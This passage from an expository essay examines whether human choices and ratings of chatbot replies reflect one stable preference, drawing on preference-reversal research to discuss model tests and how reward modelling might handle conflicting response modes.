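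### Predicting one mode's answers from another's

Since the prior has so much influence, the analyst needs a test that does not depend on how well each model fits the data it has already seen. In cross-mode prediction, she fits the noise-only, link, reweighting and process-change models to the same answers and compares their predictions for answers she has held back. She can hold back three kinds:

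- All answers about some items, to check that the weights and links apply to new items.
- All answers from some people, to check that they apply to new people.
- The ratings of some items whose choices remain in the data, to check that choices carry information about ratings.

For the last test she still needs ratings of other items, because the model learns from them how people use the rating form. She should also fit a model to the ratings alone. If adding the choices does not improve its predictions, sharing one reward between the two has not helped predict the ratings.

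The main score is the log-likelihood of the held-back answers. A model scores −0.11 if it gave 90% probability to the person's actual answer, −0.51 if it gave 60%, and −4.6 if it gave 1%, so confident errors lower the score sharply. But most pairs do not reverse, so a model that never predicts a reversal, such as the noise-only or link model, can still earn a good total. The analyst should therefore also count how many of the held-back majority reversals each model predicted in the right direction, and how often it predicted one that did not happen.

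People's consistency limits how well a model can predict their answers. If someone chooses one of two replies with probability p on each occasion, they repeat their answer with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a perfect model that names their usual favourite is right with probability p. With the 68% repeat rate reported earlier for chatbot replies, p would be 0.8 if it were the same for every pair, and a perfect model would be right 80% of the time. If some pairs were certain and the rest were coin tosses, it would be right only 68% of the time. A model that predicts 75% of answers may therefore be nearly perfect or have room to improve, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across pairs. Repeating some pairs many times would show how it is spread.

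Each model makes a prediction that could fail:

| Model | Prediction for held-back answers | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-only | The same order in every mode, with one noise level per mode | Majority reversals, or ratings that bend away from the rewards |
| Link | The same order, with ratings on one curve | Majority reversals, or stylish replies consistently above the curve |
| Reweighting | Reversals only where the attributes' leads fall in a certain range | Conflicts that no set of weights can produce |
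| Process-change | Reversals that depend on the levels of the attributes as well as the leads | The same reversals at every level |

The style weights in the running example are 0.30 and 0.60. With these weights, the reweighting model predicts a reversal between a more accurate reply and a more stylish one only when the lead in style is between 0.67 and 2.33 times the lead in accuracy. The ratio for A and B is 1.67, which is within this range. New pairs with ratios of 0.3 or 4 should not reverse.

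Another pair of replies can show whether people rate with different weights than they use to choose, or by a different rule. Reply C scores 0.4 on both accuracy and style, and reply D scores 0.1 on accuracy and 0.9 on style. C leads by 0.3 in accuracy and D by 0.5 in style, the same leads as for A and B. People who choose by the weighted sum prefer C, by 0.40 to 0.34. If they rate with different weights, D rates higher, by 0.58 to 0.40, so the order reverses as it did for A and B. If they rate by multiplying accuracy by style, C rates higher, by 0.16 to 0.09, and the order stays the same.

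### Why better predictions within one mode are not enough

Describing how people choose can improve a model's predictions of their choices, whether or not they would show the same preferences in another mode. Jumamyradov, Craig and Jakubczyk (2024), in *Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation*, added three parameters to a model of choices between health states, which let people differ in how noisy their choices were and how much they discounted later years. The log-likelihood rose from −12,225 to −10,249 among 1,017 Americans, and from −14,278 to −11,890 when they refitted the model to another 1,229. The value of a year in the worst state rose from −0.59 to −0.18 in the first sample and from −0.55 to −0.19 in the second. Every answer was a paired choice, so the study cannot show whether the original or the new value would better predict a rating or a time trade-off.

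Consistency within a mode can mislead in the same way. A model fitted only to the stated values in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment would have predicted new stated values well, but not the same people's choices.

If instead a deviation estimated on some items predicts the size and direction of reversals for other items, that supports a stable response-mode effect. Two marketing studies show why the test needs new items. *Issues in the use of ratings-based versus choice-based conjoint analysis* found that price tended to matter more in choices and brand name more in ratings, though the differences were fairly small and both methods predicted market shares about equally well. Among the Dutch yoghurt buyers, price mattered more in ratings, so a price deviation carried over from one study to the other would have had the wrong sign.

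Other mode effects seem to generalize better across settings. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports 22 studies, in six everyday settings, comparing how strongly stated prices and choices respond to context, such as whether a question describes a gain or a loss, or whether a third option makes one of the others look better. The theory it tests applies only when the options' attributes are related to market prices, because people can then use those prices as a guide. This restriction makes the theory easier to test because it also identifies products for which the difference need not appear.

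### What published tests have found

Partial pooling often improves predictions, but mostly in tests with a single kind of answer. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) describes models that estimate how often each rater confuses one category with another. Paun and colleagues (2018) pulled each rater's error rates towards a pattern common to raters doing the same task, which generally improved predictions in their simulations and examples.

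Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, tested pooling more severely. In their data, 64 people each made 138 choices between lotteries in each of two sessions a week apart. They fitted two models of risky choice, both separately for each person and with the estimates pulled towards the group mean. Pooling brought the two sessions' estimates closer together and improved the likelihood of new choices, but it did not improve the correlation between sessions or the accuracy of the simulated choices. Pulling everyone towards the group mean automatically makes estimates more alike, whereas a higher correlation would have required people's positions relative to one another to be more consistent across sessions. Likewise, if strong pooling makes the rating and choice weights look alike, that is not evidence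 that they agree.

Scheibehenne and Pachur traced the disappointing results to strong correlations between parameters within each model. Several combinations of parameters predict similar choices, so the data barely constrain any single parameter, and the prior then shrinks its estimate heavily. But an extreme estimate may be a genuine trait of the person, as they warned, and an unusual estimate for a mode can be genuine too.

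Tests across tasks have been less encouraging. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 people six tasks that measure willingness to take risks, with money at stake. Rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, with a median of 0.11. Noise in the tasks would lower these correlations even if people had one stable attitude to risk. If both tasks had a repeat reliability of 0.5, for example, a true correlation of 0.22 would appear as 0.11. But the correlations were still weak overall after Pedroni and colleagues corrected for measurement error.

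They then fitted more flexible models to three of the tasks, allowing people to distort probabilities and to weigh losses more than gains. The parameters barely correlated across tasks, and only 17% of people were best described by the same model in all three. The extra parameters therefore did not reveal a consistency across tasks that simpler models had missed. All six tasks involved choices of some kind, so using one set of parameters for all choices may still be too coarse. *Context matters* similarly found that the method of asking affected estimates of risk aversion more than the choice of theory or utility function did. It recommends estimating risk aversion in the same decision problem the estimate is meant to explain.

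Csermely and Rabas (2017), in *How to reveal people's preferences*, tested nine ways of measuring risk aversion for both repeat consistency and prediction of other decisions. They put all nine into the same format, a table in which people mark the row where they switch from one option to the other. Some people's answers changed when they repeated a table. Csermely and Rabas also compared the answers with decisions in an investment task and an auction. The method that varies the prizes and keeps the probabilities fixed was clearly the most consistent and also predicted investments best. Because all nine methods used the same format, the study can rank them but cannot show how well any of them would predict a rating or a stated price.

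Baur and colleagues tested reward models with wrong noise assumptions in two small grid worlds. The model trained on all four kinds of feedback (comparisons, ratings, stops and demonstrations) kept at least 90% of its performance when the assumptions were wrong for comparisons, ratings or stops. Models trained on a single kind sometimes kept as little as 10%. Wrong assumptions about demonstrations cut the combined model's performance to between 38% and 50%. Pooling can thus protect against a badly modelled kind of feedback, though less so when that kind carries much of the information. None of the tests gave the simulated people different reward weights for different kinds of feedback.

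### Simulating the reversals a model implies

A posterior predictive check tests whether a fitted model could have produced the reversals in the data. The analyst draws one set of parameters from the posterior distribution, simulates every person's answers with the same number of repeats as in the study, and counts the majority reversals in each direction. She repeats this about a thousand times and compares the simulated counts with the real ones.

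The repeats matter because a noise-only model also produces apparent majority reversals when people answer only a few times. Suppose 100 people each compare A and B five times by choosing and five times by rating, with a 70% chance of favouring A each time. The majority of a person's five answers in either mode will then favour A 84% of the time. About 14 people will appear to favour A in their choices and B in their ratings, and about 14 will show the reverse. The model passes if the real counts are 16 and 12, but fails if they are 30 and 8, because 30 is almost five standard deviations above the predicted count.

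Collins and James did something similar in their supplement, using each participant's joint estimates from prices and choices as the null hypothesis for their tests. This is a demanding standard for a mode effect because the joint estimates already fit both kinds of answers as closely as a single utility allows.

A prediction test should count contradictions between rankings and ratings separately by direction and by attribute, for example when the ranking favours the more original proposal and the ratings favour the safer one. The total number is not enough. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) presents a Bayesian model for reviewers who both rank and rate the same items. It allows a reviewer's ranking to contradict their own ratings, and it treats both as random deviations from an assumed truth, which can differ between groups of reviewers. Such a model could match the total number of contradictions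 without predicting that the ranking favours the same kind of item in most of them.

A reweighting model will usually pass the check on the data used to fit it, because its weights have already adapted to the reversals in that data. The check becomes informative when the analyst simulates the held-back items. If the model then produces about as many reversals as people did, but for the wrong pairs, its weights reflect how often the modes disagree but not why.

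## Whether a fitted mode parameter is a measurement error or a different preference

Suppose the reweighting model passes all these tests. People weight style at 0.30 when they choose between chatbot answers and at 0.60 when they rate them, and these weights correctly predict which new pairs will reverse. The gap of 0.30 is then a stable fact about how people answer. But answer A ranks first under the choice weights and B under the rating weights, so the analyst still has to decide which reward a system should optimise, and that depends on whether the gap is a measurement error or a different preference.

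### Three readings of the same gap

On the first reading, people have one preference and a mode distorts their report of it. The classical theory of preference assumes a single preference order. Tversky and colleagues compare this order to ordering objects by weight, where every sound method should give the same result. The system should then optimise the preference that remains after the analyst removes the distortion, but she has to know which mode causes it. The system should favour A if rating inflates the weight given to style, and B if choosing deflates it.

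Some mode effects are certainly distortions. When students predicted the market values of twelve companies, the weights depended on whether they answered in dollars or in ranks. Each company had an actual value that year, so the two modes can be graded. In the averages that Slovic and colleagues report, the predicted order has a rank correlation with the true order of 0.77 for answers in dollars and 0.63 for answers in ranks. Chatbot answers rarely have a true value to check against.

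On the second reading, people value accuracy and style the same way in every task but combine the two values by a different rule in each, as in change-of-process theory. Neither rule is then a distorted version of the other. The system can learn the attribute values once and apply the rule that fits its task. It can use the choice rule to predict which of two drafts users will keep, and the rating rule to predict how they will judge a single answer. A company that wants to know which answer serves its users better still has to choose between the rules.

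On the third reading, people form a preference between A and B while responding and have no ranking of the two that is independent of how they are asked. The analyst then has no reward to recover for this pair, and a system that optimises either set of weights optimises something that the way of asking helped to create. Other preferences can still be firm. An answer that is both more accurate and better written ranks higher under both sets of weights, so the problem arises only when people have to trade one attribute against the other.

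All three readings fit the same ratings and choices, which illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases. Psychologists and economists have therefore studied how preference reversals change with incentives, practice and feedback.

### The case for construction

Part of Slovic's case for the third reading is that reversals are hard to remove. He and Lichtenstein repeated their experiment in a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents. In one pair, the safe bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and the long shot a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott drew up a list of 13 objections and designed experiments to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted.

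Slovic also points to the reasons people think of in each mode. Irwin and colleagues asked people to choose between cleaner air and a better computer, and to put a price on each. Cleaner air is the nobler choice, while a computer has a familiar market price. As the researchers had predicted, people tended to choose the air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them reversed in this way. Slovic concludes that people build such preferences with whatever shortcuts the task suggests, such as adjusting a starting number or going with the most important attribute, rather than reading them off a "master list". His conclusion concerns important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as careers, surgical treatments and environmental policies.

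The evidence does not quite establish the conclusion, because the weights also shifted in the company predictions, where the true values did not depend on what anyone said about them.

### Plott's reply

Plott later gave the best-known defence of the first reading in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have coherent preferences but do not reveal them reliably in unfamiliar tasks. With enough practice, feedback and incentives, they make considered choices that reflect those preferences, so reversals should fade with experience.

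Prices and choices sometimes come to agree with repetition. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether had people price bets in repeated auctions. The usual preference reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and reversals were no longer more common in one direction. When people priced the bets individually instead, the first-round results were similar to the auction's, but the fifth-round results were not.

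*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) offers another explanation for the auction result. In Cox and Grether's selling auctions, the market price was the second-lowest asking price, so most people had asked for more. People who are unsure of their own valuation may lower their asking price towards the market price. The range of reasonable prices is wider for a long shot than for a safe bet, so the long shot's price can fall further. Reversals would then disappear without anyone discovering a preference. In Cox and Grether's data, asking prices followed earlier market prices.

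Loomes and colleagues therefore used auctions in which the market price was the median, so that following it would not systematically raise or lower prices. Each number in the table is a count of people, out of 175.

| | Usual reversals, round 1 | Usual reversals, round 6 | Opposite reversals, round 1 | Opposite reversals, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices | 49 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| Buying prices | 39 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

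Practice barely reduced the usual reversals, and the total number of reversals rose slightly. But it did reduce another inconsistency, the average gap between what people asked for the long shot and what they would pay for it, which fell from £1.46 to £0.53. Loomes and colleagues suggest that people can learn from an auction not to haggle, but get no sign from it that they have overvalued one bet relative to another. Each person made the direct choice only once, so we cannot tell from the study how many of these reversals would remain if people repeated the choice.

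More practice can create a new inconsistency. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that moderate market experience removed the usual reversals and further experience produced the opposite ones. They found little sign that people followed market prices, but strong evidence that people lowered their bids after a bad outcome. If people had been converging on a stable preference, they should have stopped changing their bids once they reached it.

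Experience before the decision may work better. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used the pair of bets from 1971 and let 42 people watch each bet played ten times before they answered. Among those who chose the safe bet and set unequal prices, 27% of 26 people priced the long shot higher, compared with 56% of 16 people in a group that had watched nothing. With so few people, chance may account for some of the difference. Kim and Hoffman think that watching mainly corrected an exaggerated fear of the safe bet's small chance of a loss. If so, people learned about the odds, which they could do whether or not they already had a settled preference.

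Penalties can also make people consistent. Loomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Chu and Chu that forced inconsistent people through cycles of losing trades. The participants soon became consistent and stayed so with new bets. However, this only shows that people can learn to avoid a penalty for contradicting themselves, which they could have done by changing either their choices or their prices.

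Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence for Plott's hypothesis mixed, and cite several experiments in which practice did make choices more rational. But a settled preference may still not be the true one. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, in *Preference Discovery*, model people who have true preferences and learn them by trying things. The preferences these people learn eventually stabilise, but may still differ from their true ones, partly because people grow too pessimistic about goods they have not tried.

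Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recounts a more basic objection from Kahneman. Plott treats rational behaviour as normal and looks for psychological causes only when people deviate from it. Kahneman compared this to studying optical illusions while taking accurate vision for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly in clear air. Similarly, the choice weights need an explanation as much as the rating weights do, and an analyst cannot assume that only one set comes from a psychological quirk.

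### When a flexible model explains the evidence away

Preference reversals are the main evidence against a single stable preference. A model with separate weights for each mode fits them, so critics can accuse the analyst of using extra parameters to explain away the evidence. Whether they are right depends on what she does with the parameters after estimating them.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a case in which the accusation is fair. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about health risks, but inconsistently. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose fitting a model with parameters for how the patient distorts probabilities and how much more losses weigh than gains. The doctor then replaces these parameters with the values that expected utility theory requires and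 decides by the corrected model, which treats the inconsistency as a bias and removes its influence on the treatment.

Infante and colleagues object that this assumes the patient contains a rational agent whose preferences the biases obstruct. In one of their examples, students valued a coffee mug at a median of $7.12 when they already owned it and $3.12 when choosing between the mug and money. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong. *The econ within or the econ above* replies that purification needs no inner agent, only the idea that a person's attitudes should fit together. That answers the psychological objection, but two opposite corrections can make attitudes fit together equally well. For example, a person is coherent whether they weight style at 0.30 everywhere or at 0.60 everywhere.

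An analyst does the same as the doctor if she estimates the 0.30 gap, calls it rating bias, sets it to zero and trains the chatbot to prefer A. The finished reward doesn't show that raters put B first.

The accusation fails if she publishes the gap with its uncertainty and shows which decisions it changes. She can report that A ranks above B under the choice weights but below it under the rating weights, and list the other pairs that reverse in the same way. Readers then learn more about the conflict than they would from a count of reversals, and they can reject her view of which mode to trust.

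### When a high temperature hides it

A noise-only model can conceal the same conflict by treating the answers in one mode as random. Suppose someone chooses between A and B ten times and rates them ten times, always choosing A but rating B higher. The model then fits a firm preference and one very noisy mode, although the person's answers never varied within either mode.

The misfit is easy to find, because ten coin tosses all favour an option named in advance only once in 1,024 tries. But the analyst will miss it if she reports only the rewards and temperatures, or if each person answers only once in each mode. She can also miss it if she counts reversals without recording their direction. In Collins and James's experiment, for instance, the noise model nearly matched the total number of price reversals but not the split between the two directions.

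The noisier mode also has less influence on the reward, so an analyst who thinks she has treated ratings and choices alike may have let one of them determine the reward.

### Validity before aggregation

Training a chatbot on human feedback assumes that people have preferences about its replies, that the task captures those preferences, and that combining many people's answers recovers the signal. Researchers have debated how to combine answers from people who disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should first ask whether the answers are preferences at all, which neither kind of model establishes.

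They distinguish four kinds of answer, each of which calls for a different response:

- A non-attitude comes from someone with no preference to report, and researchers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference carries some information, but calls for caution and a better question.
- A measurement artefact, such as a rating from someone who misunderstood the task, means that researchers should repair the form or screen the annotators.
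- A genuine preference can serve as training data, even if it is not yet fully formed.

They accept that richer noise models, with parameters for each annotator or item, could fit all four. But a single noise distribution cannot distinguish an answer that contains no information about values from one that is informative only for a particular wording.

They still think training on a 75% preference for reply A can be defensible, particularly if the preference is constructed and different contexts draw attention to different legitimate considerations. For example, someone might pick A in the three contexts out of four that bring accuracy to mind. Someone else might always pick the first reply on the screen, and see A first three times out of four. A random-choice model assigns both people the same preference for A, but the second person has shown no preference between the replies.

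The consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose are not enough to interpret a mode effect. Participants in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment were consistent both when choosing and when stating values, so repeating either task alone would not have revealed a problem. A test across modes would have detected the conflict, but a genuine preference that one mode distorts would also fail that test. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that annotators can apply different meanings of "helpful" with perfect consistency.

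Modelling can also start before the question of validity is settled. An analyst needs a model to tell a mode effect from noise, and she can use the fitted gap to decide where to look for invalid answers. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say that validity checks should precede or accompany other improvements, and that repeating even a small subset of items can help.

### What to do when the modes conflict

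The analyst can trust one mode and give her reason. She might say that people made fewer mistakes in that mode on questions with known answers, or that the mode resembles the decisions the system will serve. The argument for valuing health by time trade-off used the second reason. But Slovic warns that saying people "overprice" a long shot does not make their choices the true preference. If the analyst's reason is wrong, the system will make the same mistake on every pair of options that the modes rank differently, and more answers will not correct it.

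She can instead act only where the modes agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give a formal version of this rule for choices that depend on context. Roughly, x counts as better than y if people never choose y when x is available. The rule never overrules anyone's choice, but it leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose one answer in each pair leads on accuracy and the other on style, and each lead is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The two sets of weights then disagree on 45% of pairs, and adding a third mode with a style weight of 0.20 would raise that to 54%.

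The word "never" is also too strict when answers are noisy. Someone who picks the better option 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of doing so in all of 20 choices, so the analyst would have to apply the rule to fitted weights or majorities. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard choices people made when they could not properly attend to or process the information. Infante and colleagues note that this makes the rule more decisive but requires a judgement about which answers are faulty. A chatbot also still has to respond when the rule gives no ranking.

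A third possibility is to keep both rewards and pick the answer with the smaller worst-case loss. Picking B loses 0.06 if the choice weights are right, and picking A loses 0.18 if the rating weights are right, so this rule recommends B. But it compares losses on two scales that the data do not align. If the analyst multiplies every choice reward by four and divides β_c by four, the choice probabilities stay the same, but the loss from picking B becomes 0.24 and the rule recommends A. She also has to decide which rewards to include, and an extreme one can dominate the result.

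Finally, she can show people their conflicting answers and ask again. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* describes two public forums on energy policy in West Germany where participants' intuitive judgements conflicted substantially with the values a formal procedure drew from them. They were eager to resolve the inconsistencies.

How people respond after considering both versions of a question can help to separate the three readings. Kahneman told Sugden about an informal study in which people imagined arriving at a theatre and finding that they had lost either their ticket or its price in cash. Those who considered the lost ticket first often refused to buy another, then switched to buying after they considered the lost cash. Those who considered the lost cash first decided to buy and didn't change their minds. Since both groups ended up deciding to buy, they may have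 had a settled view that the lost-ticket question obscured. But when Kahneman confronted people with their conflicting answers about a policy described in terms of lives saved or lives lost, they were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed to them the true one.

An analyst could run the same test with chatbot answers, showing half the people their choice first and the other half their rating first. If both groups settle on A, that supports the first reading. If people side with whichever of the two they saw last, or cannot decide, construction becomes more likely. Sugden doubts that people's judgements about which response expresses their true self are independent of context, so the analyst would also need to vary how she asks them to reconsider.

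Asking again takes time, and the interviewer may influence the result, as the experimenter in 1971 may have done when she pressed students to reconsider. Slovic and two colleagues accept this influence and want surveys designed for it. They say designers of environmental surveys should work as architects who help to build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists who uncover one. The philosopher Douglas MacLean sees the danger in medicine, where a doctor who explains the options also helps to construct the patient's preference and has to do so without dominating the patient. A company that asks users to reconsider has the same difficulty and may also have a commercial interest in the answer.

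Interviewing people about every pair of chatbot answers is too slow. The analyst can rely on the fitted weights where they agree, and interview people only about the trade-offs on which the weights conflict.
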